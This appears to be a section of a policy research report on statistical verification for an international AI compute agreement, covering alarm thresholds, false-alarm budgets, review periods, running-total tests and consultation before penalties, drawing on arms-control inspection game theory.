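A targeted response requires a suspect, and separate signals for each party don't always identify one. If a Chinese developer secretly trained a model in a Malaysian data center, the alarm would be about Malaysia. Cutting off Malaysia's chips might punish a government that didn't know about the training and leave the developer free to rent capacity elsewhere.

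Parties must also be able to make the cost of a response fall mainly on the suspect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, study large groups in which any member might be someone who never cooperates. They show that cooperation breaks down if such members always end up better off than the average. Compulsory fines can solve this problem, but rewards for contributors don't, because nobody can make non-contributors pay for them. Cooperation is harder to sustain when it brings large benefits to everyone, because cheaters receive them too. A state that secretly trains AI still enjoys whatever safety the others' restraint provides, so a penalty has to outweigh that benefit as well as the gain from the secret run.

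Most penalties also hurt the states that impose them, so a country asked to stop selling chips to a suspected violator may prefer that another supplier do so instead. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) analyzes groups that expel defectors even though the remaining members are worse off in a smaller group. Members might therefore not carry out the threat, but the paper finds that expulsion can still sustain cooperation.

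A halt to chip exports would badly hurt a small host, and the exporters could easily bear it. It is much harder to think of a penalty that 18 other states could impose on the United States or China that would deter a secret training run without hurting those states nearly as much. The other power would also probably not settle for trade measures.

The two kinds of response could therefore cover different parties. Suppose 20 parties suspended restraint only after an alarm about the United States or China, and penalized the other 18 individually. Collective suspensions would then be as rare as in an agreement between the two powers alone. Restraint would hold 93% of the time instead of 58%, and false alarms about hosts would no longer weaken the threat against the powers. If an American or Chinese developer hid a run in a host's data center, the rule would have to count it as an alarm about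 the developer's own state. Otherwise the hosts would become the obvious place to cheat.

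## Setting the alarm threshold

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each party has a 1% chance of a false alarm per quarter and worked out the consequences. The parties could instead agree how often they can tolerate a false alarm anywhere in the group, and raise the threshold until they stay within that limit. The limit applies to all the year's tests combined. Here it is a 5% chance of at least one false alarm a year, or about one such year in twenty.

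A higher threshold also misses more violations. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes a monitoring system by its "identification curve," which plots the chance of accusing a violator against the chance of accusing a complying state at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system to another point on the same curve, while better monitoring raises the whole curve. A rating based only on the detection probability ignores false accusations. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which verification earned "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90% of the time, and O'Neill points out that a government could get a perfect score on it by accusing everybody.

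### Dividing a fixed budget

If the secretariat runs N independent tests a year, each with a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of a year with no false alarm is (1 − α)^N. Call the annual budget A. Setting (1 − α)^N equal to 1 − A and taking the Nth root gives

α = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/N)

With 20 parties and four reviews a year, there are 80 tests. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm at 5%, the Šidák correction sets the false-alarm rate for each test at 1 − 0.95^(1/80), or about 0.064%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.0625%. It holds even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The choice between the two changes the detection rate by less than half a percentage point.

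| Parties | Tests a year | False-alarm rate per test | Threshold, in standard deviations | Detection per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.64% | 2.49 | 70% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.26% | 2.80 | 58% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.13% | 3.02 | 49% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.064% | 3.22 | 41% |

The threshold rises slowly as the number of parties grows because very large errors are rare under a bell curve. But a violator's readings center on three standard deviations, so even a small rise near that point causes many more violations to go undetected.

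Each new member therefore weakens the check on all the others. When a third state joins the United States and China, the chance of catching either of them in a given review drops from 70% to 64%, even though the two are monitored exactly as before. The effect shrinks as more members join, and the twenty-first lowers the chance of detection by only about half a percentage point.

The parties have to recalculate the threshold each time a state joins to stay within the false-alarm budget. An agreement that kept the two-party threshold of 2.49 would have a 23% chance of a false alarm each year with ten parties and a 40% chance with twenty. But a higher threshold makes violations harder to detect, so whenever a state applies, the founders have to choose between checking each other less well and accepting more false alarms.

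They could avoid repeating that choice by holding back part of the budget from the start. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) deals with tests that arrive one after another, with no known end. Its version of the Šidák correction gives each test a fixed share of the budget, and the shares add up to one however many tests follow. Suppose the United States and China took half of the annual budget and reserved the other half for later members. They would detect each other's violations 61% of the time from the first quarter, instead of 70%, but new members joining would not lower that rate. Later members would have to divide the reserve among themselves.

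Both corrections are stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur together, as *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) notes for brain imaging. In an AI agreement, this would probably reduce detection only slightly. If half of the variance in ten parties' errors were shared by all of them, the Šidák threshold would produce a false alarm in about 4.1% of years instead of 5%. An exact threshold would bring the rate up to 5% and raise detection from 49% to 52%, but the secretariat would need a reliable estimate of the correlation to set it.

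The size of the false-alarm budget matters more. With 20 parties, a budget of 10% a year would raise detection from 41% to 50%, while 5% over ten years would cut it to 20%.

### Giving some parties a larger share

The shares of the false-alarm budget don't have to be equal. Genetic studies test hundreds of thousands of places in the genome at once, and researchers often have some idea beforehand where to look. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) reviews methods that multiply each test's false-alarm rate by a weight. The chance of any false alarm stays within the budget as long as the weights average one and the researchers don't choose them by looking at the results.

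In an agreement of 20 parties, the two leading AI powers could together get half of the budget. Each would have a weight of 5, and each of the other 18 parties a weight of about 0.56. Detection would rise from 41% to 61% for the powers and fall to 35% for the rest. Given the bell curves of the running example, this division is best if catching a violation by a power is worth about seven times as much as catching one by another party, taking into account both the harm and the likelihood of each violation. Giving the powers 90% of the budget would raise their detection only to 68% and lower it to 21% for the others.

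Roeder and Wasserman found that good weights help a great deal and bad ones usually do little harm, especially when only a few tests get large weights. The example roughly fits this. Compared with equal shares, the weights raise the chance of catching a power that cheats by 20 percentage points. If the secretariat had misjudged which states to worry about and a host cheated instead, the chance of catching it would be six points lower than with equal shares.

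That comparison assumes a violator can't choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator will take whichever route is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. If an American or Chinese developer can move a forbidden run to a host's data center without raising its home state's signal, it faces a 35% chance of detection per review, compared with 41% under equal shares. In that case, the unequal division makes detection less likely.

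This division is also open to a political objection, because a complying power would set off false alarms about nine times as often as a complying host. Washington and Beijing would have to accept a rule that singled them out, and if the weights reflected judgments about who was likely to cheat, every state would want to dispute its own. Those judgments would be hard to defend. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) concede in *Inspection Games over Time* that in many applications inspectors can estimate only very roughly, if at all, what states would gain from cheating and lose from exposure. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that nuclear inspection officials wanted "a technical solution of a political problem" when they tried to cover states with different incentives by fixing one detection probability for all of them.

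One reply is that the powers might want the extra scrutiny, since each mostly fears a secret run by the other, and a larger share of the budget improves the chance of finding one. The other is to use a formula that applies to everybody. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) does this for routine inspections, using game theory to distribute effort among states so that each is deterred. It justifies the approach by citing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. For AI, the simplest common formula would probably be based on the size of the breach.

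### Scaling the threshold to the size of the breach

The running example assumes that a violation always shifts the signal by three standard deviations. Larger violations shift it more and are much easier to catch. At the 20-party threshold of 3.22, the chance of detection in one review is 11% for a shift of two standard deviations, 41% for three, 78% for four and 96% for five.

Adding parties looks less harmful when measured by the size of breach they can detect. Two parties can detect a shift of three standard deviations 70% of the time. Twenty can detect a shift about a quarter larger, 3.73 standard deviations, equally often. Reducing the measurement errors by a fifth would make up the difference. Whether the parties should mind missing the smaller breaches depends on what they want from the agreement. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations asked that verification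 allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating, while the Reagan administration insisted on strict compliance with every provision. The earlier standard suits a large agreement better, if its members can agree on how much computation is significant.

Suppose they decide that the smallest dangerous run uses 30,000 chips, and suppose, as before, that honest errors have a standard deviation of 1% of a country's chips. A run of that size shifts the signal by three standard deviations for the United States and China, with a million chips each, and by six for each of 18 hosts with 500,000 chips.

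The secretariat could set the alarm at 24,900 unexplained chips for every party. Honest error would trigger it for the powers about as often as in a two-party agreement, and almost never for the hosts, for whom it lies five standard deviations out. The combined false-alarm rate for all 20 parties would stay within 5% a year. The probability of detection would be 70% for the powers and 85% for the hosts. Because the threshold is the same for everyone in chips, the unit that matters, the false-alarm rates would differ without anyone having to rank states by trustworthiness.

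This result holds only if hosts with fewer chips also have smaller errors. A host with inexperienced engineers might have errors of 2%, which would make its signal no clearer than a power's. A common threshold also does not address a run split among several countries, unless the secretariat adds up each developer's portions.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

Some fields have stopped trying to prevent every false alarm. A researcher who screens thousands of genes may accept a few mistakes among the discoveries, provided most are real. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false. It ranks the results from most to least suspicious. The most suspicious must pass the full Bonferroni test, but the limit is twice as lenient for the second, three times as lenient for the third,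 and so on. Any result that ranks above one that passes also counts as positive.

Limiting the share of alarms that are false brings almost nothing when an agreement is working. If nobody is cheating, every alarm is false, so limiting that share is the same as limiting the chance of any false alarm. Roeder and Wasserman make the general point that the method detects little more than Bonferroni when real signals are rare. It would help if several states cheated in the same quarter, perhaps as a bloc. With 20 parties, two suspicious readings would both count as alarms at 3.02 standard deviations instead of 3.22. But whether a state at 3.1 was accused would then depend on another state's reading, which would be hard to explain to its government.

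Another version of the idea uses Bayes' rule to set the threshold so that at least half of all alarms are real in the long run. If each party has a 1% chance of cheating in a quarter, the threshold must be 2.45 standard deviations, which detects 71% of violations regardless of the number of parties. But false alarms still become more likely as parties join, and 20 complying parties would have a 44% chance of at least one a year. The threshold also depends on a guess about how often parties cheat. If the agreement deters cheating so well that the chance is 0.1%, the same standard requires a threshold of 3.39, and detection falls to 35%, which would weaken the deterrence.

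Tolerating a set number of false alarms makes more sense where each one does little harm. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which examines how spacecraft could check satellites for nuclear warheads, sets its false-positive rate at one in 1,000. This leaves at most about ten cases for a second, closer inspection. An AI agreement could similarly set a lower threshold if crossing it led only to an inquiry.

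### How much detection is enough

Whether 41% is too low depends on what a violator stands to lose. The deterrence condition for a targeted response took a false alarm to cost a complying state as much as a true one costs a violator. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, counts the two costs separately. In that version a state complies if

d × K > b + α × F

where b and K are again the gain from cheating and the penalty for it, and F is what a false challenge costs a complying state. The last term is there because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. At the strict thresholds in the table α is tiny, so the condition is close to detection probability times penalty exceeding the gain.

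K has to be more than 1.4 times b with two parties, twice b with ten, and 2.4 times b with twenty. For a host that would gain little from a secret run and could lose its supply of chips, a detection rate of 35% is probably enough. It might not be enough for the United States or China, because the other parties would struggle to impose a penalty that large.

Under a collective suspension, a stricter threshold can improve deterrence. If 20 parties with four-quarter suspensions moved from a 1% false-alarm rate to the threshold of 3.22, a violation would be much less likely to set off an alarm. But restraint would hold 95% of the time instead of 58%, so the parties would lose more from a suspension. The threat would then deter cheating worth up to 1.55 quarters of mutual restraint instead of 1.4. In a two-party agreement, where false alarms are already rare, the stricter threshold slightly weakens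 deterrence.

Gan finds that a fairly low chance of detection can be enough to deter a secret advance. With the payoffs used earlier, a 32% chance of discovery makes a secret advance worth no more than complying. If the violation spanned four quarterly reviews before it succeeded, a detection chance of about 9% at each would be enough. Gan also points out that 68% of secret advances would still succeed at this level. The calculation depends on the other government estimating its own interests the same way, and a state that fears a decisive breakthrough may want a much wider margin.

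These conditions suggest first finding the thresholds that deter cheating, then checking the false-alarm rate. Avenhaus and Krieger note that practitioners usually take a conventional false-alarm rate such as 1% or 5%, and that it would be more natural to derive the rate from the inspector's aims. Their procedure has not been used in practice because it needs both sides' payoffs. In Weissenberger's model the best threshold is the highest that still deters, since any lower one only adds false alarms. With 20 parties and a penalty of three times the gain, that threshold would produce a false alarm in 2.4% of years, well inside the 5% budget. With a penalty of only 1.5 times the gain, the rate would be 34%, and the parties would need a heavier penalty or better instruments.

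Setting the threshold slightly too high is much worse than setting it slightly too low, because deterrence fails all at once in this model. A secretariat that doesn't know b exactly should therefore set the threshold lower to leave a margin. Weissenberger also considers partners who would comply anyway and partners whom no threat would stop. If either kind is likely enough, a threshold chosen to deter is the wrong one, because the parties may do best not to verify reliable compliers at all and need to detect determined violators even though they can't deter them.

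### Cheating just under the line

Game theorists who study inspections assume that the violator knows the rules and picks the best way around them. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) uses worked examples to develop one of the field's basic ideas, a guaranteed probability of detection, which holds whatever method the violator chooses.

In the running example that guarantee is weak. A state could hide a third of a full violation each quarter, which would shift its signal by only one standard deviation. After three quarters it would have done as much hidden computation as in one full violation. Under the two-party threshold, its chance of having set off an alarm would be 19%, compared with 70% if it had done everything at once. Under the 20-party threshold, the chances are 4% and 41%. Adding parties therefore reduces the chance of detection proportionally more for a state that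 spreads out its violation. However, training on a third of the chips takes about three times as long, and the delay may lose the state a lead in AI. A test on the total over several quarters would also pick up the full violation, but with several quarters' worth of random error.

States would be unlikely to accept penalties under a rule they couldn't read, even though a secret threshold might make it harder for them to stay just below it. Avenhaus and colleagues also describe an advantage of publishing it. An inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it becomes the leader in the game, and the inspected state has to adapt.

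### More ambiguous evidence from a better system

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials asked for verification that would leave as little doubt as possible about Soviet compliance. O'Neill's paper gives a counterexample to that goal, a small model in which the better of two verification systems leaves its user less sure whether the other side is complying.

In O'Neill's model, an inspected state decides whether to cheat. It knows how much it would gain from cheating without being accused, a value between 0 and 1. The observer knows only that all values in that range are equally likely. The state loses 1 if it cheats and is accused, and gets 0 if it complies. The observer sees an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent" and then decides whether to accuse. The observer gets 1 if the state complies and is not accused, −1 if the state cheats and is not accused, and 0 after any accusation.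 O'Neill works out the equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone, for an original indicator and an improved one.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" if the state complied | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, given a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
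| Chance that it cheated, given an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

After a "guilty" reading, the observer with the improved indicator is exactly undecided. The reading itself is stronger evidence than before, but the observer also knows that few states would dare to cheat against so good a system, and the second consideration outweighs the first. The observer is still far better off. From the payoffs in the model, the average result rises from 0 to about 0.77. (O'Neill's table gives 0.73 and 0.89, apparently because it adds the loss from unchallenged cheating where it should subtract it.)

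In a second example, the better indicator raises cheating slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The observer uses it to accuse more cautiously, which cuts the chance of accusing a complying state from 24% to 10% and leaves a violator's risk of being accused almost unchanged. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also found that better verification could have paradoxical effects.

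O'Neill concludes that the parties should judge a system by the violations it deters and the false alarms it avoids, and that opponents of arms control could block worthwhile agreements by demanding certainty. The model has one observer, one suspect and a single yes-or-no indicator, and a false accusation does the accused no harm. Its percentages therefore don't carry over to a treaty, but the mechanism should. If an AI secretariat had deterred nearly everyone, its alarms would be hard to believe, and a government could easily mistake this for a reason to replace the system.

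In the same example, an observer with the improved indicator acts on only 62% of "guilty" readings. If it could bind itself to acting on 66%, a cheater would face an even chance of accusation, no state in the model would gain by cheating, and the observer's average result would rise to 0.93. But every "guilty" reading would then be false, and because the observer would know this, dropping the matter would always look sensible. O'Neill therefore left such commitments out of the model, since a modeler would have to identify what would force a government to keep them.

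A treaty could supply part of that force by fixing the threshold in its text and requiring the secretariat to report every alarm. Governments would still decide on the response, and their voting rule would act as a further threshold. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies such voting rules in military alliances. In a coalition of four that needs two votes to retaliate, retaliation follows a real attack about 92% of the time, averaged over a range of assumptions about how well the members judge. Requiring a third vote would make mistaken retaliation rarer but the threat less credible.

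## Choosing the review period

The 5% yearly limit on false alarms leaves open how often the secretariat should judge each party. Quarterly reviews of 20 parties split that 5% among 80 tests. If the secretariat instead judged each party once a year on its combined evidence, it would run only 20 tests and could give each a larger share. The evidence would also be more reliable, since random errors in different quarters tend to cancel out. But the secretariat would learn nothing until the end of the year.

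### Adding up the evidence

When independent errors add up over T quarters, their spread grows only by a factor of √T. A violation that lasts m of those quarters raises the total by 3m, so it shifts the total by

3m / √T standard deviations

A violation that continues all year shifts the yearly total by six standard deviations. With 20 tests a year, the alarm threshold is 2.80, and the secretariat would catch the violation 99.9% of the time. With four separate quarterly tests, each with a threshold of 3.22, it would catch the violation 88% of the time. But a violation lasting one quarter shifts the yearly total by only 1.5 standard deviations, because the other three quarters add error but no evidence of a violation.

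The table assumes 20 parties and a 5% yearly chance of any false alarm. Its middle columns give the chance that a violation starting on January 1 and continuing all year has already set off an alarm.

| Review period | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months | Violation lasting one quarter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 41% | 66% | 80% | 88% | 41% |
| Half-year | 0% | 89% | 89% | 99% | 19% |
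| Year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% | 10% |

By the middle of the year, half-yearly reviews are already more likely than quarterly reviews to have caught the violation, even though the secretariat has judged only once. Reviewing more often than quarterly lowers that chance further if the secretariat judges each period separately. With monthly reviews, the violation would have only a 36% chance of setting off an alarm by the end of the year.

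The parties could also divide the budget between two kinds of test. If they assigned half to quarterly tests and half to a test of the yearly total, the chance of an alarm in the first quarter would fall from 41% to 34%, and the chance of one by the end of the year would still be about 99.9%. This split seems worthwhile unless nearly all the violations that matter are short.

Pooling helps on much shorter timescales too. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from a power meter that the operator didn't control. An operator who varied the amount of work in each training step as much as possible could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the verifier would catch at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A one-day delay does almost no harm. But a verifier that treated every day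 as a separate test would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm a year at a single site, so it would need to pool results across days before accusing a state.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, studied the same choice for nuclear material. At the end of each period, an inspector compares the amount of material that should be in a facility with the amount counted there. If the time of detection doesn't matter, and a violator gains only by diverting a certain total amount, the inspector does best to add up the differences from all periods and test only the total. The closing count of one period is also the opening count of the next, so an error in that count raises one period's difference, lowers the other's by the same amount and drops out of the total. This should also apply to chip inventories.

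### Why reviews can't be too rare

Economists call this a review strategy. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) considers an employer who sees only whether each task succeeds, which depends on both luck and the worker's effort. The employer pays the normal wage for a fixed number of periods and then counts the successes. If the worker has met a quota, a new review begins. If not, the two spend some time on the worse terms they would have without cooperation before starting a new review.

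The quota is the number of successes expected from proper effort, minus a margin of error. In Radner's construction, the margin grows more slowly than the number of tasks reviewed but faster than the standard deviation of the number of successes. Suppose proper effort succeeds 80% of the time and the margin is the number of tasks raised to the power 0.6. With 25 tasks, the margin is about 7, which is 28% of the tasks and 3.4 standard deviations. With 400 tasks, it is about 36, which is 9% of the tasks but 4.6 standard deviations. The longer review leaves less room for slacking, and an honest worker fails it less often.

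Radner proves that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation with periodic reviews. Longer review periods require more patience, because a later penalty deters less. A government that values each year at 70% of the one before would give a penalty a year away about 23% less weight than the same penalty a quarter away. Less frequent reviews also make short violations harder to deter. With a yearly total, a targeted penalty would have to be worth more than ten times the gain from one quarter of cheating, compared with 2.4 times under quarterly reviews.

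The worker in Radner's model can also coast, because extra effort brings no benefit once the quota is either safe or out of reach. A state could do something similar under a yearly total. If its readings for three quarters added up to zero, it could cheat in the fourth with only a 0.5% chance of an alarm, compared with 10% for a state that didn't know its total. The secretariat could keep the total secret until the end of the year, although a state that knows its own records could probably guess some of it.

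Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, give a more general reason to delay results. They compare three changes that are equivalent when players see each other's actions perfectly: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

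The running example shows why faster reporting can hurt. Take a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection probability of 91%, and let b be the gain from one quarter of cheating. If every alarm brings a penalty, the penalty must be at least 1.16b to deter cheating, and a complying party loses an average of 0.058b a quarter to false alarms. Now suppose the secretariat reports two quarters together, and a penalty follows only if both set off alarms. One quarter of cheating raises the chance of a penalty from 0.25% to 4.55%, so the penalty must be about 23b. But a complying party is penalized so rarely that its average loss is 0.058b per half-year, half the previous rate. If the secretariat reported the first quarter early, a party that had set off no alarm would know it could cheat in the second quarter without being penalized.

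But the penalty has to be 20 times as large. With b at 1.4 times the quarterly value of mutual restraint, as in the earlier examples, the penalty would be worth about 33 quarters of restraint. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that this trade-off is general. Pooling makes the evidence more reliable but requires larger rewards and punishments, and for patient players the two effects nearly cancel if the signals show who deviated. The maximum gain from secrecy and pooling is then a factor that grows very slowly with patience. Leaving aside a constant, this factor is about two when players discount each quarter by 2%.

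Earlier models found large gains from delaying results because they didn't allow the group to shift future benefits from a suspect to the others. An AI agreement that relies on collective suspensions has the same limitation, so the case for delaying results is stronger there than in an agreement that penalizes suspects individually.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also find that the best review length is on the order of 1/(1 − δ) periods, where δ is the discount factor. With quarterly periods and a δ of 0.98, that is about 50 quarters. The time a training run takes therefore limits the review period of an AI agreement much more tightly than discounting does.

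### Running totals

With a cumulative-sum test, the secretariat does not have to fix the length of the review in advance. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the test in 1954 for quality control in factories. Each quarter the secretariat takes the party's reading, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the secretariat resets it to zero. An alarm occurs when the total passes a limit, which can happen in any quarter.

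The usual allowance is half the shift that the test should detect, which makes the allowance 1.5 standard deviations here. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm across 20 parties at about 5%, the limit has to be about 1.86.

| Quarter | Reading | Reading minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
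| 5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 (alarm) |

The high reading in the second quarter was a chance error, and the next ordinary reading cancelled it out. None of the readings came near 3.22, so testing each quarter separately would have missed the violation.

With this test, a continuing violation has a 36% chance of setting off an alarm within one quarter, 81% within two, 95% within three and 99% within four. Compared with separate quarterly tests, the chance of detection is five percentage points lower after one quarter but 15 points higher after two. The average wait for an alarm falls from 7.3 months to 5.7. Monthly updates would shorten it only to just over five months, because they divide the same evidence into smaller pieces.

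The running total also prevents coasting. A state can't build up credit from low readings, because the total never goes below zero.

Choosing the allowance requires a guess about how states will cheat. A state that spread its violation over three times as long would raise each reading by one standard deviation, which is less than the allowance, so its total would keep returning to zero. Lowering the allowance to 0.5, with a limit of about 5.5, would let the secretariat catch the slower violation after 11 quarters on average, compared with 19 years for separate quarterly tests. But a full-speed violation would then take about 2.8 quarters to catch instead of 1.9.

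A state that knew its running total could also stop cheating whenever the total came close to the limit. Avenhaus and Zamir analyze a game in which early detection matters and the violator can retreat in this way after a bad reading. The equilibrium equations were too complex for them to solve exactly, so they worked out numerical examples. Retreating does slow the violator down, which has some value to the other parties if the purpose of cheating is to get ahead.

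### Errors that outlast the review

Pooling doesn't remove systematic errors, such as the inefficient chip use that distorts compute accounting, because they add up just as a violation does. If a complying party's readings run one standard deviation too high, its chance of a false alarm in a year is about 5% under quarterly tests and 21% under a yearly total. A longer review therefore protects parties with unbiased readings but makes false alarms more likely for parties whose readings run high, because they look the same as states cheating slowly.

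The secretariat has to allow for the extra uncertainty from a lasting error even if it doesn't know the error's direction. If half of the variance in a party's errors came from an error that stayed the same all year, a yearly total would catch a year-long violation 84% of the time instead of 99.9%. Radner's results also depend on luck being independent from one period to the next, and he doubts that the analysis would carry over if a single random event affected the whole relationship.

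*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, describes a systematic error that is the same for all measurements in a nuclear inspection period but changes between periods, mainly because inspectors recalibrate their instruments. An AI secretariat could get the same effect by recalibrating its power meters every quarter or moving them between sites. An error that would have lasted all year would then last only three months, and the errors would average out over four quarters.

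Recalibration won't help if legitimate work causes the false alarms, as when a program's power use has the same regular rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for in training. The secretariat could instead learn each party's normal reading and subtract it. But if a state was already cheating when the agreement began, its normal reading would include the cheating.

### Training runs that finish first

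A prohibited run might end before the review that would reveal it. Sensible training runs have a maximum length, because chips and methods keep improving and a developer who starts later can overtake one who started too early. If the resources for a run grow by a factor of G each year, the longest sensible run lasts 1/ln G years. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses annual growth factors of 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for the computation a dollar buys, which gives 8.6 months. It found that training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around 2027.

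*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also accounts for budgets growing 3.5 times a year and arrives at a training time of about 4.5 months. It notes that evaders would train for longer if regulation slowed progress. In the extreme case where only chips kept improving, at the paper's figure of 1.37 times a year, the formula gives more than three years. An agreement that slowed progress would therefore give the secretariat more time to catch a violator.

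Suppose a run takes 4.5 months and starts the day after a review. With quarterly reviews, one review would take place before the run ended, and it would have a 41% chance of detecting it. A half-yearly review would have a 57% chance, but it would come six weeks after the run ended. For a nine-month run, half-yearly reviews are better, since they offer an 89% chance of detection three months before the run ends. A late finding can still lead to a penalty, which may be enough to deter a state if the lead it gained isn't decisive.

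A review also has to leave time to respond before a secret program catches up with the paused leader. Gan assumes a 12-month catch-up time at the start of a pause, so a half-yearly total could leave up to six months to respond. Two years later, when the catch-up time is 5.7 months, a half-yearly total would come too late. If the rival starts with as much computing power as the leader, the catch-up time is 4.4 months at the start.

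Growth in computing power also weakens the evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's total stock grew at that rate, a run that takes six months on a fixed share of its chips would take only 2.4 months on the same share a year later. If honest errors stayed at the same percentage of the country's total computation, the run would raise one quarterly reading by 2.4 standard deviations, instead of two readings by three standard deviations each. The chance of catching it by the time it finished would fall from 66% to 21%.

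A review period that suits the first year of an agreement may be too long by the third. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. They could reconsider the review period at the same meeting.

Some prohibited work would be too quick for periodic reviews to catch. Under the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), post-training, the further training of a finished model, would be illegal above 10²³ operations. At the speed the proposal assumes, 160 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that limit in about a week. A run that small also wouldn't show up in a large country's quarterly accounts. The proposal relies on other measures, such as limiting the connections between chips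 so that they can answer users but can't train models, and switching off chips that nobody can adequately check. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance to supplement inspections.

### Fixed, random and staggered dates

The date of a review matters more when the evidence is a snapshot, such as an on-site inspection, because a state that knows the dates can cheat between reviews and clean up before the next one. If the chips' records cover every day since the last review, a state that cheats just after a review only delays detection.

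With fixed half-yearly inspections, a run of 4.5 months can always fit between two of them. If the secretariat picked two dates a year at random, the chance that at least one fell during the run would be 61%. But once both inspections had taken place, a party could cheat for the rest of the year without being inspected. The secretariat could avoid this by drawing lots every month with a one-in-six chance of an inspection. It would still carry out two a year on average, and the chance of one during the run would be about 56%.

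Avenhaus and Krieger's *Unannounced interim inspections* (2011) examined whether inspectors should plan surprise visits to nuclear facilities in advance or decide on them step by step, given that a visit can produce a false alarm. For two visits in a period, the inspector's best strategy and both sides' payoffs were the same either way. An AI secretariat could perhaps, then, draw up a sealed schedule at the start of the year and let the parties check it afterwards for favoritism, but only if nobody leaked it.

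Reviewing parties at different times would spread out the secretariat's work. With 20 parties and half-yearly reviews, it would judge three or four a month. Staggering the reviews wouldn't change the yearly number of tests or the chance of a false alarm, as long as errors were independent. But it would make shared errors harder to recognize, because the secretariat could no longer see several parties' readings rise together after a software update. The secretariat could keep that comparison by collecting evidence from everyone at the same time and staggering only the detailed analysis.

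Chip inventories in particular need a common date. If the secretariat counted Malaysia's chips in March and Indonesia's in May, a developer could ship 30,000 chips from Malaysia to Indonesia in between and have them counted twice, which would hide another 30,000 running a prohibited program elsewhere.

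## Consultation between an alarm and a response

In most of the calculations so far, an alarm leads straight to a response. If the parties respond only when an inquiry confirms the suspicion, consultation works as a second test. The alarm threshold can then stay fairly low, because a complying party that crosses it has to explain itself but does not lose its chip supply.

### The two-stage calculation

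With quarterly reviews and α = 1%, 20 complying parties set off an average of 0.8 false alarms a year. If an inquiry clears 95% of them, the rest become false findings, or confirmed violations that never happened, at a rate of 0.04 a year, which is one every 25 years. Each review sets off an alarm for 75% of real violations. If the inquiry wrongly clears 10% of those, the two stages together catch 67% of real violations per review. A single test with the same rate of false findings would need a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations and would catch only 39%.

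The 95% and 10% figures are illustrative, since nobody has held such inquiries for AI, but they are plausible. Suppose an inquiry produced one new reading, as informative as the original review and with independent errors, and confirmed the alarm only if that reading was above 1.64 standard deviations. It would clear 95% of false alarms and wrongly clear 9% of violations.

The next table varies the share of false alarms that the inquiry clears. Its last column gives the largest share of real violations the inquiry could wrongly clear and still do as well as a single strict test.

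| False alarms cleared | Average time between false findings | Detection by a single test with the same rate of false findings | Violations the inquiry can afford to clear by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 years | 66% | 11% |
| 80% | 6 years | 55% | 27% |
| 95% | 25 years | 39% | 49% |
| 99% | 125 years | 24% | 69% |

An inquiry that clears 95% of false alarms is worth having even if it lets almost half of violators go, but one that clears only half of false alarms must let few violators go to be worthwhile. An inquiry that clears violators as often as innocent parties has the same effect as ignoring alarms at random.

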